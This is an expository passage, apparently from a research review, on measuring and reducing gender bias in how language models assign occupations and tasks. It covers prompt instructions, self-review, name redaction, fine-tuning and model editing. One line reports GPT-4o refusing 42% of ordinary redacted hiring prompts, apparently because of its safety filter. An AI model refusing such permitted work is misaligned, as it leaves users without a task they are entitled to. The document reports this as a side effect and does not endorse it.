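Llama 3.1 was also more likely to recommend a woman if an advertisement mentioned career counselling or writing, and less likely if it mentioned web development or computer hardware. Within computing, it linked typing and Microsoft Office with women, and more technical work with men.

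### Using labour data in a correction

In *Unboxing Occupational Bias* (2024), Gorti, Chadha and Gaur compared the jobs that models suggested for women with US labour data, and used the data to choose examples of biased sentences. To try to correct the models, they put up to 32 examples in the prompt, with corrected versions, and reported an average reduction in bias of 65%.

The method uses several different targets for corrected output. Some corrected examples remove the group, so that "The Indian man works as a software engineer" becomes "I am a software engineer". Others reverse a stereotype, as in "The black woman works as a software engineer". In the multiple-choice test, the right answer is "cannot determine", so a model that matched the labour statistics exactly would have failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "cannot determine" every time, even without examples, and got a perfect bias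 score of 0.

Gorti and colleagues also wrongly state in their labour data that women make up 19.8% of the US workforce across all occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives 47.1% for 2025. Training a model towards the lower figure would teach it to underestimate women's share of the workforce.

### What statistics exist for tasks

There is little labour data to use for individual tasks. O*NET lists the tasks in each occupation and rates their importance, but it does not publish separate ratings for women and men. The American Time Use Survey does report women's and men's activities separately, and it distinguishes cooking from cleaning or childcare. However, it records almost all time at a paid job as "work", whether the person was testing software or in a meeting. The survey could supply a target for household tasks, but not for tasks within software engineering.

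Some tasks are also separate occupations, and the figures for those occupations offer a rough substitute. In 2025, women were 50.6% of software quality assurance analysts and testers and 44.0% of computer systems analysts, probably the closest occupation to eliciting requirements. But people who test software all day may differ from developers who test for a few hours a week. Most of the 56 tasks in the translation study, such as removing dead code or asking coworkers, are not separate occupations.

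A firm could use its project records to count who does each task. These counts would be a sound basis for answering questions about the firm, but a poor target for assigning its work, because they would reflect any bias in how managers have divided the tasks so far.

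## Correcting a task by instructions, examples and reasoning

A developer who has chosen a target can try to reach it by adding or removing text in the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

### One staffing prompt, rewritten five ways

Suppose a manager gives a model this prompt:

"Maria, Helen, James and Peter are software engineers. Each has five years' experience and has done every kind of work on the product. Give each of them one task: interviewing customers, designing the interface, writing the payment code or testing the release."

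The table shows five possible corrections. The wordings are illustrations and do not come from any study.

| Correction | Change to the prompt | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | Add "Please be fair and avoid bias" | Names, tasks and a vague request |
| Specific instruction | Add "Ignore names and gender when you decide who designs the interface and who tests the release" | Names, tasks and a rule about two of the tasks |
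| Balanced examples | Add two past assignments. In one, a woman writes the payment code and a man designs the interface. In the other, they do the reverse | Names, tasks and a pattern to copy |
| Review | After the draft answer, add "Would you have chosen differently if the names had been swapped? If so, revise your answer" | Names, tasks, the draft and a question about it |
| Names removed | Replace the names with "Engineer A" to "Engineer D", in random order | Tasks only |

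Let y be the assignment, x the description of the tasks and the engineers' experience, and n the names. The original prompt gives the probabilities P(y | x, n). Adding an instruction or example c changes them to P(y | x, n, c). The names are still in the prompt, so c has to counteract their influence and may undercorrect or overcorrect. Removing the names gives P(y | x), which stays the same if Maria and James swap names.

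The two examples have to mirror each other because a model may copy any pattern in them. If the only example gave the payment code to a woman, the model might reverse the stereotype. Examples can also come from a model's own output. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reuses programs that passed a bias test. These examples are meant to keep the model from deleting every mention of traits such as gender, which some programs legitimately need.

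### A general request for fairness

In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) tested how much a single sentence can do. They asked nine models what salary an Indian computer science graduate should expect, changing one detail about the graduate at a time, such as caste, religion or gender. For two otherwise identical prompts with salaries a and b, they calculated

Gap = 100 × |a − b| / [(a + b)/2].

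With "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" added to the English prompts, the average gap shrank for seven of the nine models. It fell most for Sarvam 105B, an Indian model, from 46.8% to 34.9%. It barely changed for DeepSeek V3.2 and grew for GLM 5.1. With prompts in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, only GLM 5.1 got worse.

A general request to avoid bias can also reduce it for some occupations and increase it for others. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) reports that debiasing prompts made OpenAI's video generator less biased for occupations associated with men but more biased for nurses and elementary school teachers.

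### Six instructions with similar messages

*Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Chen, C R and colleagues, 2022) compares six debiasing instructions using its own test, OccuGender, which covers 20 occupations that are mostly male in US labour statistics and 20 that are mostly female. The paper's current version uses ten open models from 2023 and 2024.

OccuGender has two kinds of prompt. One is a direct question about the gender of, say, a plumber, to be answered in one word. The other is a pronoun test, in which the model continues a text such as "I recently met a plumber." The researchers calculate the shares of male, female and other answers from the model's word probabilities, counting "they" as other.

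They tried the six instructions on ten of their 50 prompt templates. The table gives the male share of answers minus the female share for the male-dominated occupations, in percentage points. A negative number means more female answers than male.

| Instruction (shortened) | Gemma-2-9B, pronoun | Mistral-7B-Instruct, pronoun | Gemma-7B-Instruct, pronoun | Gemma-7B-Instruct, direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
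| None | 89 | 86 | 85 | 100 |
| Imagine a world with no gender bias | 74 | 20 | −7 | 97 |
| Do not think in gender stereotypes | 76 | 37 | 58 | 100 |
| Assume all genders are equally represented in all occupations | 56 | −9 | 19 | 100 |
| Remember that many people work in jobs associated with another gender | 47 | −12 | −17 | 100 |
| Avoid stereotypes and use all pronouns equally often | 41 | −8 | 30 | 100 |
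| Assume equal representation and write about all genders equally often | 41 | −27 | 18 | 99 |

No instruction brought Gemma-2-9B's gap below 40 points. The instruction in the bottom row cut the male share from 93% to 45%, but the female share stayed at about 4%, while "they" and similar words rose from 2% to 51%. That is about halfway to the goal for a developer who wants the model not to guess gender, but it does not raise the female share for one who wants equal numbers of women and men.

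Mistral-7B-Instruct changed much more, and four of the six instructions reversed its gap. The same instructions changed Gemma-7B-Instruct's answers in the pronoun test but hardly affected its answers to direct questions about the same occupations. But telling it to imagine a world with no gender bias had a plainly harmful effect on direct questions about female-dominated occupations such as nurse, raising its share of male answers from 21% to 84%.

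Chen and colleagues varied only occupations. A model could follow the instruction to assume equal representation in every occupation and still write "she" for the engineers who elicit requirements and "he" for those who test.

### Telling a model to ignore gender

No study published in 2026 appears to test an instruction that names one task within an occupation. The closest studies use instructions that name the irrelevant attribute. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score 60 Japanese résumés from 1 to 10, each under both male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The researchers then told the models, in Japanese, to completely ignore the candidate's name and gender and judge only skills, experience and achievements.

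They found no meaningful reduction in bias. The gap between women and men, measured in standard deviations of the differences within pairs, fell from 0.38 to 0.29 for GPT-4o and from 0.31 to 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but rose from 0.07 to 0.13 for Llama 3.3 70B.

Even when an instruction narrows the gap between groups, it may make individual decisions worse. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, adapted 65 scenarios from an earlier dataset, each ending in a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared a model's answer when the prompt gave the person's race and gender with its answer when the prompt left them out, using

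Error = average of |R − R_blind|, where R = log [P(yes) / P(no)].

R_blind is the value of R without race or gender. An error of zero would mean that the model decided exactly as it would have without these details.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
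| Answer from a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every correction increased the error, although the three instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups. Both can happen if an instruction makes a model more favourable to everyone. The groups then end up closer together, but each answer moves further from the one the model would have given without the details. A large error doesn't always change the decision. When R is 6, the probability of "yes" is already above 99%, so a rise to 10 makes little difference.

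The last row matters for any correction that asks a model to review its work. The conversation included a version of the scenario without race or gender, and the model was told to answer from that version alone. With the original details still in its context, the average differences between groups were no longer significant, but its answers stayed far from the blind ones.

### Keeping the names out

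Christian and Mazor also gave the models a tool for sending a redacted prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. If the redaction is complete, race and gender can't influence the copy's answer. But GPT-4.1 used the tool in only 35% of cases when told to answer as if it did not know the person's race and gender, and almost never when told not to discriminate. A developer can redact every prompt automatically instead of leaving the choice to the model.

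Hoffstedde and colleagues used a program to replace names with a placeholder, which removed nearly all of the advantage for women. But GPT-4o then refused to answer in 42% of cases, apparently because its safety filter reacted to the redacted text. Developers therefore have to check that a model still performs the task after the correction.

Other words can also reveal gender or carry associations of their own. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had models estimate salaries from résumés with identical work histories. One experiment with 300 résumés separated the effect of names and pronouns from that of descriptions, such as "technical lead" in place of "people manager". The male-coded descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role. Removing the names would not remove this difference. The difference may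 not all be bias, since an employer might have a good reason to pay a technical lead more. But in a staffing prompt, such phrases often describe tasks that managers assigned in the past.

Removing names suits decisions about candidates. It can't help with a translation or a story in which the model itself supplies the gender.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many newer models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. If r is the reasoning text, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is

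P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) P(y | x, r),

where the sum runs over every text the model might write. Reasoning can reduce bias if the text often notes that a name says nothing about ability, and can increase it if the text spells out a stereotype.

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) used the Word Association Test, in which a model sorts words between two names or groups. They covered 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and ran each test 50 times with and without reasoning. The table shows the average bias scores for all 15 stereotypes and for the three about gender. A score of 1 is fully stereotypical, and each arrow goes from the score without reasoning to the score with it.

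| Model | All 15 | Career or family | Science or arts | Power or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 → o3 | 0.41 → 0.13 | 0.99 → 0.23 | 0.64 → 0.28 | 0.58 → 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 → 0.18 | 1.00 → 0.03 | 0.60 → 0.10 | 0.70 → −0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 → 0.49 | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.57 → 0.64 | 0.69 → 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 → 0.46 | 0.51 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.34 | 0.75 → 0.74 |

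The average over all four pairs fell from 0.49 to 0.30, but nearly all of the improvement came from the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Some scores got worse. On age, o3 scored 0.75, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4.1. On weight, Claude moved from −0.13 to −0.72, further from zero in the anti-stereotypical direction. Associations between skin tone and good or bad words hardly changed for any model.

Some of these comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning better than others. Claude and Gemini each ran with reasoning switched on and off, while GPT-4.1 and o3 are separate models that may differ in other ways. For Llama, the researchers added "let's think step by step" to a prompt that also told the model not to include any additional text. That instruction probably kept the model from reasoning, so its unchanged scores are weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help.

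Apsel and Jones then repeated the test with words that have no link to social groups, such as "restore", which tends to appear near positive words, and "cause", which tends to appear near negative ones. Reasoning made no significant difference to these associations in any model. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may work by bringing in values from the model's training, rather than by weakening associations in general. If so, reasoning may do less to correct a task-level association that few people would recognise as a stereotype, such as one between quality assurance and women, but no one has tested this.

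Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*. They gave five open models multiple-choice questions about gender that lacked the information needed to answer, so "unknown" was always correct. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3 8B's share of correct answers on BBQ from 43% to 76%, but lowered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's share on StereoSet from 78% to 69%. Some of the reasoning was logically coherent but still ended in a biased answer.

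### "Could you be wrong?"

A user can also question an answer after the model has given it. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o to divide 14 words between Sara and John. It gave all seven family words to Sara and all seven career words to John. Hills then asked, "Could you be wrong?" The model replied that its answer had followed traditional gender-role stereotypes, and offered to revise the list. Hills repeated the exchange more than ten times with similar results, and found comparable behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

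This shows that a model can identify a stereotype in its own answer, but Hills didn't score a revised list, so it is unclear whether the question reduces bias. All three of his examples began with a flawed answer, so it is also unclear whether the model would report bias just as readily after a balanced one. The method also depends on someone asking the question, and a manager who sees a plausible staffing plan for four people may have no reason to. Borah and Mihalcea made self-review part of the procedure in their staffing scenarios and added worked examples.

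### Wording, context and unforeseen tasks

Small changes in wording can determine whether a prompt helps. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that when GPT-3.5, now a very old model, was asked to think step by step and ensure fairness, the gender bias score of its programs rose from 21% to 31%. Adding "You are a fair and impartial code developer" to the start of the prompt lowered the score to 17%, but the overall bias score across seven attributes was still higher than with no correction.

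The wording of the user's question also affects how models treat different groups. Nair and colleagues asked for the same economic advice in two or three ways and checked whether the models ranked the five gender identities in the same order. In English, the average of the lowest rank correlations between phrasings was 0.14, where 1 would mean an identical order. A developer who tests a correction with one phrasing therefore can't assume it will work with another. Sivakumar and colleagues likewise found that prompts changed the amount of bias inconsistently.

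Simple anti-bias instructions can also fail when a prompt includes realistic context. Keita and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which this happened with hiring prompts.

Another problem with a specific instruction is that someone must foresee the task. The rule in the staffing prompt covers interface design and testing, but not interviewing customers. Listing all 56 software engineering tasks would make the prompt long and would still miss any task outside the list. The developer also has to know which way the model leans in that use, since testing leaned towards men in translations and towards women in the student teams.

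Prompts can also have side effects. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked models from 2023 and 2024 to give reasons for their hiring decisions. This didn't consistently reduce bias, but it made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

### When prompts are a reasonable choice

Prompts are still worth considering despite these problems, because they are easy to try and undo. A developer can run the same staffing requests with and without an added sentence, swap the names, and keep the sentence only if it helps. For GLM 5.1, this test would have led the developer to leave out the request for fairness. Prompts are also among the few corrections available to a firm that uses a commercial model without access to its weights.

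Corrections made in the prompt are also easy to fit to a particular use. A firm can give the same model one correction for staffing requests and another for translations or stories, so that each applies only where its target makes sense. Prompting may be enough when the firm knows the task in advance and can test the prompt on realistic requests.

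## Correcting a task by further training

Unlike an instruction in a prompt, a correction from fine-tuning stays in place for every later prompt, as do the effects of any mistakes in the training examples.

### Four training cases for interface design

Suppose a model tends to give interface design to women and payment code to men, even when two engineers are equally suited to both. The developer needs to measure the bias before writing training examples, because a guess about its direction may be wrong. Hoffstedde and colleagues found that all five of their models favoured women on matched résumés, so training those models to favour women more would have widened the gap.

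The developer then writes short staffing cases and swaps the names, leaving the qualifications where they were:

| Case | Experience | Interface design | Payment code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maria has built interfaces, James payment systems | Maria | James |
| 2 | James has built interfaces, Maria payment systems | James | Maria |
| 3 | Helen and Peter have each done both | Helen | Peter |
| 4 | Helen and Peter have each done both | Peter | Helen |

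Cases 1 and 3 match the stereotype, and cases 2 and 4 reverse it. In cases 1 and 2, the interface goes to the person who has built interfaces, so experience predicts the answer and gender doesn't. Cases 3 and 4 have the same prompt but opposite answers, which teaches the model to pick each person about half the time. A real training set would need many more names, in varying order, or the model might learn something specific to the name Maria.

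Researchers call this kind of swapping counterfactual data augmentation. A two-sided set, like the one above, contains both the original and swapped versions, while a one-sided set contains only the swapped ones.

A program that swaps words mechanically may turn "her" into "him" where the sentence needs "his", or produce a sentence about a man on maternity leave. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, argue that such text differs too much from the model's original training data, and that training on it makes the model worse at ordinary language. They had a larger model, Llama 3 8B, rewrite each swapped sentence with more natural context. They then discarded the rewrites for which the smaller model's uncertainty about meaning was highest, for example the top 30%. In tests on five small models,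 this reduced bias more than plain swapping did and preserved more of their language ability. With staffing cases, a developer would also have to check that the added context hadn't given one engineer a qualification the other lacked.

### How a one-sided set reverses a stereotype

If a developer deleted cases 1 and 3 because they are stereotypical, the man would design the interface in both remaining cases. A model could then get every answer right by always assigning interface design to the man.

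Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is larger the less probability the model gives to the answers in the examples. Let k be the share of examples in which a woman gets the interface, and q the model's probability of choosing a woman. If we leave qualifications aside, the average loss is

L = −k log q − (1 − k) log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = k. With all four cases, k is 0.5 and training pulls the model towards parity. With only cases 2 and 4, k is 0. A model that starts at q = 0.9 will pass 0.5 and, if training continues, keep going towards 0.

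Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* that further training can overcorrect a bias. They trained models on only the anti-stereotypical sentences from StereoSet, where a score of 50 means no preference. Mistral 7B's overall score fell from 65.2 to 47.6, slightly past parity. Llama 3 8B's result depended on the test. Its gender score fell only from 75.3 to 69.1 on StereoSet, but from 60.3 to 40.1 on CrowS-Pairs, another set of paired sentences. A developer who looked only at StereoSet would have concluded that the model needed more training.

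The training method and the balance of the data both matter. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on equal numbers of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, the score rarely dropped below 50. They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other. The score then kept falling for as long as training continued, so they would have had to stop at the right moment. Their own method trains the model away from stereotypical sentences and towards anti-stereotypical ones, and swaps the two sets if the score for a category falls below 50. The four models they corrected ended up with overall StereoSet scores between 49.9 and 51.7.

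A small overshoot can still be an improvement. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that a correction moved TinyBERT, a very small model, from 58.2 to 46.2 on CrowS-Pairs. The model now leans the other way, but its score is less than half as far from 50 as before.

### Training on staffing decisions and the reasons for them

Borah and Mihalcea tested this kind of training on task assignment. For each of the 111 scenarios they had used to measure bias, they wrote one stereotypical and one balanced assignment, which made 222 training examples.

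In one stereotypical example, a law firm has Michael plan the legal strategy and Robert cross-examine the witnesses, while Lisa organises the case files and Anna schedules client meetings. The balanced version assigns one man and one woman to each kind of task, so Anna plans the strategy and Michael cross-examines, while Lisa organises the files and Robert schedules the meetings.

GPT-4 then wrote a short reason why each assignment was or wasn't biased. The training examples presented an assignment and asked for this reason, so the training covered judging assignments but not making them. Some of the reasons are weak. In an example about a family road trip, GPT-4's reasons for finding no bias include that Michael, who is packing the car, has taken on a "traditionally feminine role".

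Eight people checked the examples, with two working on each quarter of the set. Borah and Mihalcea measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where A is the share of examples on which two people agree and C is the share on which they would agree by chance. The average kappa was 0.823. If chance agreement was 50%, this means that the two people agreed about 91% of the time. They agreed with GPT-4 on 86% of the examples, which leaves about one in seven in dispute.

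Borah and Mihalcea fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B on either the full set or only the balanced half. They kept back a fifth of the examples to test whether the models could tell biased assignments from balanced ones:

| Model | Before training | Balanced half | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 80% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 59% | 33% | 69% |

GPT-4 got 83% right without further training. The percentages for GPT-3.5 fit a test of 46 examples, so it got seven more right after training on the full set. The models trained on the balanced half had never seen a biased example and, unsurprisingly, usually answered that there was no bias.

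### Adding self-review

The second correction was a prompt. After an agent proposed its first assignment, Borah and Mihalcea gave it a definition of implicit bias and told it to criticise and revise the assignment. One version of the prompt included three biased and three unbiased examples. The researchers also combined this self-review with fine-tuning.

They tested the corrections on 32 new scenarios about media and film or about planning and development, two areas that the training examples did not cover. Their bias score ranges from −1 (fully anti-stereotypical) to 1 (fully stereotypical).

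Combining fine-tuning with self-review worked best for both fine-tuned models. GPT-3.5 scored 0.01 with fine-tuning, self-review and examples. Mistral 7B's lowest score was 0.16 in the ordinary discussion and 0.06 when every agent had a private instruction to claim the same task. Fine-tuning reduced bias more than self-review did, and its effect was visible before the agents began their discussion. GPT-4, which Borah and Mihalcea could not fine-tune, overcorrected to negative scores after self-review.

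In the discussions, Mistral 7B made less biased assignments after training on the balanced half than after training on the full set, even though that training had made it much worse at recognising bias. So a model's ability to explain what is wrong with an assignment is a poor predictor of how it will assign work.

The low scores need careful interpretation because the self-review prompt described the arrangement that scores zero. It told the agents to split the stereotypically male tasks between a man and a woman, and to do the same with the stereotypically female ones. A model can follow this instruction and still have the same associations as before.

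A score of zero isn't always fair, either, because random choices average 0.33 in scenarios with two women and one man. In one such test scenario, Lisa, Ana and Jack have to recalibrate a camera, decorate a guest lounge and proofread scripts for a news broadcast. A model can average zero here only by never giving Jack the camera.

The characters in these scenarios also have no listed skills, so the experiment can't show whether a corrected model would still choose the better-qualified person. Cases like 1 and 2 above would fill this gap, and the design would be easy to repeat with a current model.

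### Training towards a chosen distribution

Paired examples set the target indirectly, through the share of each answer. Shrestha and Srinivasan instead included the target in the loss by training models directly on their bias score, D. D is half the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the desired shares p and the model's shares q. It is zero when p and q match and grows as they differ more.

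When the target was equal shares, they simply averaged the score over all occupations and trained the model to reduce it. Matching labour statistics was harder, because some occupations started much further from their target than others. They sorted the occupations into three groups: up to 30% women, 45% to 55%, and 70% or more. For each group c, they then used the loss

L_c = λ_c × D_c / (μ_c + α_c),

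and averaged it over the groups. D_c is the average bias score in the current batch of examples, and μ_c is a moving average of that group's scores, updated after every batch:

new μ_c = β × old μ_c + (1 − β) × D_c.

β, which is between 0.60 and 0.95, sets how slowly the moving average μ_c changes. If male-dominated occupations have a score of 0.20 and female-dominated ones 0.04, and both scores are close to their moving averages, dividing each by its μ_c gives about 1. This prevents the male-dominated group's higher score from outweighing the other group's in training.

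The other two terms have little effect. The constant α_c is at most 0.00001, far smaller than the scores. The weight λ_c is supposed to fall when a group's scores are unstable, but its formula has a lower limit. With scores this small, λ_c should always equal that limit, which is 0.8 for groups far from the target and 1 for the rest.

Shrestha and Srinivasan used 225 US occupations and short sentences such as "My sister works as a nurse". They corrected three masked models, which predict a hidden word from the text on both sides of it, and two autoregressive models, which predict the next word. They tested all five on occupations and sentence patterns that were not in the training data.

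| Model | Type | Reduction, equal shares | Bias score, labour statistics | Reduction, labour statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Masked | 99.6% | 0.107 → 0.043 | 60% |
| BERT-base | Masked | 99.5% | 0.136 → 0.045 | 67% |
| BERT-large | Masked | 99.4% | 0.076 → 0.027 | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Autoregressive | – | 0.123 → 0.057 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Autoregressive | – | 0.118 → 0.051 | 57% |

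(The Llama models were already close to equal shares, so they had no correction towards that target. For labour statistics, the masked models also had an extra loss term to preserve their language ability.)

Equal shares are probably easier to learn because one rule covers every occupation, including new ones. To match labour statistics, the model has to work out where an unfamiliar occupation belongs.

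The adaptive loss made only a small difference overall. Without the extra language term, it reduced the masked models' bias by 60% to 67%, compared with 61% to 65% when every occupation had equal weight. It helped some groups more than others. For female-dominated occupations in DistilBERT, it reduced bias by 57%, compared with 43% under equal weighting.

### Why the level of the correction matters

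Shrestha and Srinivasan call their approach "coarser" than earlier methods, which adjusted the associations between particular gendered words and jobs. Their approach corrects the overall share of each gender in an occupation, and its training sentences don't mention tasks.

A model can satisfy such a loss without any change at the task level. If its shares of men for two equally common tasks are 0.9 and 0.1, the occupation's bias score is 0 and training has nothing to correct. If the developer scores each task separately against a target of equal shares, the average is

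½ × ½ × [log(0.5/0.9) + log(0.5/0.1)] ≈ 0.26.

The same loss would work for tasks if each task had its own p and q, and the developer could group tasks by how skewed they are. Equal shares would be the simplest target because few labour statistics exist for single tasks.

### Choosing job advertisements with little bias

A firm that needs a correction for only one use can take its examples from that use. An early case is Borchers, Gala and colleagues (2022), in *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements*. They collected 1,275 real advertisements for 15 jobs from a British website and scored them by how often they contained words that earlier research had linked with men. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on different selections:

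| Correction | Change in bias score |
|---|---|
| Prompts asking for unbiased or inclusive advertisements | −1.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 1,163 advertisements | −17.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the 127 least biased | −41.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the 125 most biased | +9.0% |

The choice of advertisements mattered more than their number. But Borchers and colleagues used the same score to select the advertisements and to grade the results, so their method guaranteed some of the improvement. They also found that combining fine-tuning with prompts made the results worse, whereas Borah and Mihalcea got their best results from a combination.

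Their preliminary test again shows that the bias found depends on whether one looks at job titles or at tasks. When they prompted GPT-3 for the gender of someone in a given job, it produced a male word about 99% of the time for software developers, but only about half the time for testers. Someone debiasing a model by job title would therefore have made no correction for testers, although DeepL used "he" every time for a software engineer who tests.

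### When the associations appear

Models acquire many of these associations during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, when they learn from a huge collection of text. *Rewriting History* (2025) provides direct evidence of this. Researchers swapped the gendered pronouns in pre-training documents that mentioned stereotyped professions, then trained models on the result. The swap narrowed the accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences in both model sizes tested, for both male and female stereotypes.

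Gadhia and colleagues studied what happens next in OLMo 3 7B, which went through three later stages of training. The first was fine-tuning on about 2.1 million requests and responses. The second was direct preference optimisation, and the third rewarded the model for correct answers to problems that a program can check.

These stages made female characters more common in the model's stories, but the differences between occupations were far larger than this shift. Across the original model and the three later versions, the odds of a female character were 8.2 times as high for secretaries as for artists, but only 0.23 times as high for engineers, 0.14 for programmers and 0.006 for carpenters. The analysis gives each occupation one ratio for all versions, so it can't show whether later training narrowed the differences.

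Gadhia and colleagues did not vary the task, but the same arithmetic would apply if they had. Suppose women make up 20% of a model's characters for one task and 60% for another. If later training multiplies the odds that a character is a woman by 3.14 for both tasks, the total increase in OLMo 3, the shares become 44% and 82%. The first task moves closer to parity and the second moves further away, but the association between task and gender, measured as an odds ratio, does not change.

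Later training also changed stories in which the prompt stated the worker's gender, and a developer who only counted female characters would miss this change. After every stage, the content of stories about men was more varied than in the original model, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For stories about women, the increase was 0.27 after the first stage and not significant after the other two.

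If the associations date from pre-training, a correction to the original model might also work in versions built from it. Liu and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on the original Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, then loaded them into the instruction-following versions without further training. The stereotype score fell from 65.2 to 53.6 for Mistral and from 66.0 to 50.8 for Llama. Their own fine-tuning on anti-stereotypical sentences had lowered Mistral's score by almost 18 points, so their conclusion that ordinary fine-tuning cannot change biases learned in pre-training is too strong.

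## Correcting single associations inside the model

Model editing, unlike fine-tuning, assumes that a model stores an association in a particular place, where an engineer can find it and change it.

### A bias treated like a fact

Engineers first used model editing to correct facts. *BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Simon Rattle as principal conductor of the Berlin Philharmonic. A successful edit makes it name Kirill Petrenko, even when a user rewords the question, without changing its answer about when the orchestra was founded. If a model stores the link between testing and men in the same way, an engineer could weaken that link without changing the rest.

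Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for this kind of storage in four versions of BERT. They found one to three neurons (single units inside the model) per stereotype on average, with little overlap between stereotypes. They then switched off the 13 to 18 neurons found for each of nine categories, such as gender or age. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts a text, rose by about 70% to 130% on sentences expressing the stereotypes. But it also rose by 30% to 100% on sentences about the other categories, so the neurons did more than store one bias. Higher perplexity shows only that the model became less sure of the stereotype, not that it treated the groups equally.

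More recent work has also looked for neurons linked to a whole category. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) tries to identify feminine, masculine and neutral neurons.

### Fairness Stamp, step by step

In *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced Fairness Stamp (FAST) to correct individual biased statements. They write each statement as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Mom", "is more likely to" and "take care of the child". Changing the subject to "Dad" gives the counterfactual.

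The next step is to find the layer that contributes most to the bias. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, to the next. FAST runs the model three times. To illustrate with a task, suppose the biased prompt is "James, a software engineer, spent the day" and the object is "testing":

1. The engineer runs the biased prompt and saves the hidden states. The probability of "testing" is 0.06.
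2. The engineer runs the prompt with "Maria" in place of "James". The probability falls to 0.02.
3. The engineer runs the "Maria" prompt again, but replaces one layer's hidden state with the one saved from "James". The probability rises to 0.05.

The total effect of the name is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04. Restoring this one layer recovers 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 of it, which is the layer's indirect effect. The engineer repeats the third run for every layer and picks the one with the largest indirect effect.

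FAST then adds a small two-layer network, the stamp, beside the chosen layer's feed-forward network, the part that processes each token separately. If h is the input, the new output is

FFN′(h) = FFN(h) + Act(hK′ᵀ)V′,

where K′ and V′ are the stamp's weights and Act is a function that sets negative numbers to zero. The original weights stay frozen. The stamp adds a little over 1% to the number of weights in both BERT and Llama 2 7B.

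Training adjusts the stamp to reduce

L = L_e + αL_s1 + βL_s2.

L_e is the average absolute gap between the probabilities of each biased statement and its counterfactual, so the target is equal probabilities. L_s1 uses KL divergence to measure how much the edited model's predictions after the same prompts differ from the original model's. L_s2 does the same for simple prompts such as "Mom is", to preserve the model's knowledge about each group. L_e and L_s1 conflict because closing the gap necessarily changes some predictions. Chen and colleagues set α to 40 and β to 0.1. When they trained BERT with L_e alone, the bias disappeared, but the model's predictions changed for almost half of a set of common facts.

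### Fairness, generalisation and specificity

An edit should correct the bias, carry over to other wordings, and leave the model's other knowledge unchanged. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) call these aims fairness, generalisation and specificity in an earlier, shorter paper, *Large Language Model Bias Mitigation from the Perspective of Knowledge Editing*. The table shows the results for gender, in per cent. The ideal stereotype and paraphrase scores are 50.

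| Measure | BERT, before → after | Llama 2 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness: stereotype score, StereoSet | 60.3 → 51.2 | 66.3 → 55.7 |
| Fairness: stereotype score, CrowS-Pairs | 57.3 → 49.7 | 65.4 → 51.6 |
| Generalisation: paraphrased biases | 59.2 → 50.8 | 66.2 → 54.8 |
| Specificity: unchanged answers about common facts | 100 → 95.8 | 100 → 78.6 |
| Preference for meaningful over meaningless text | 84.2 → 86.3 | 88.8 → 86.9 |

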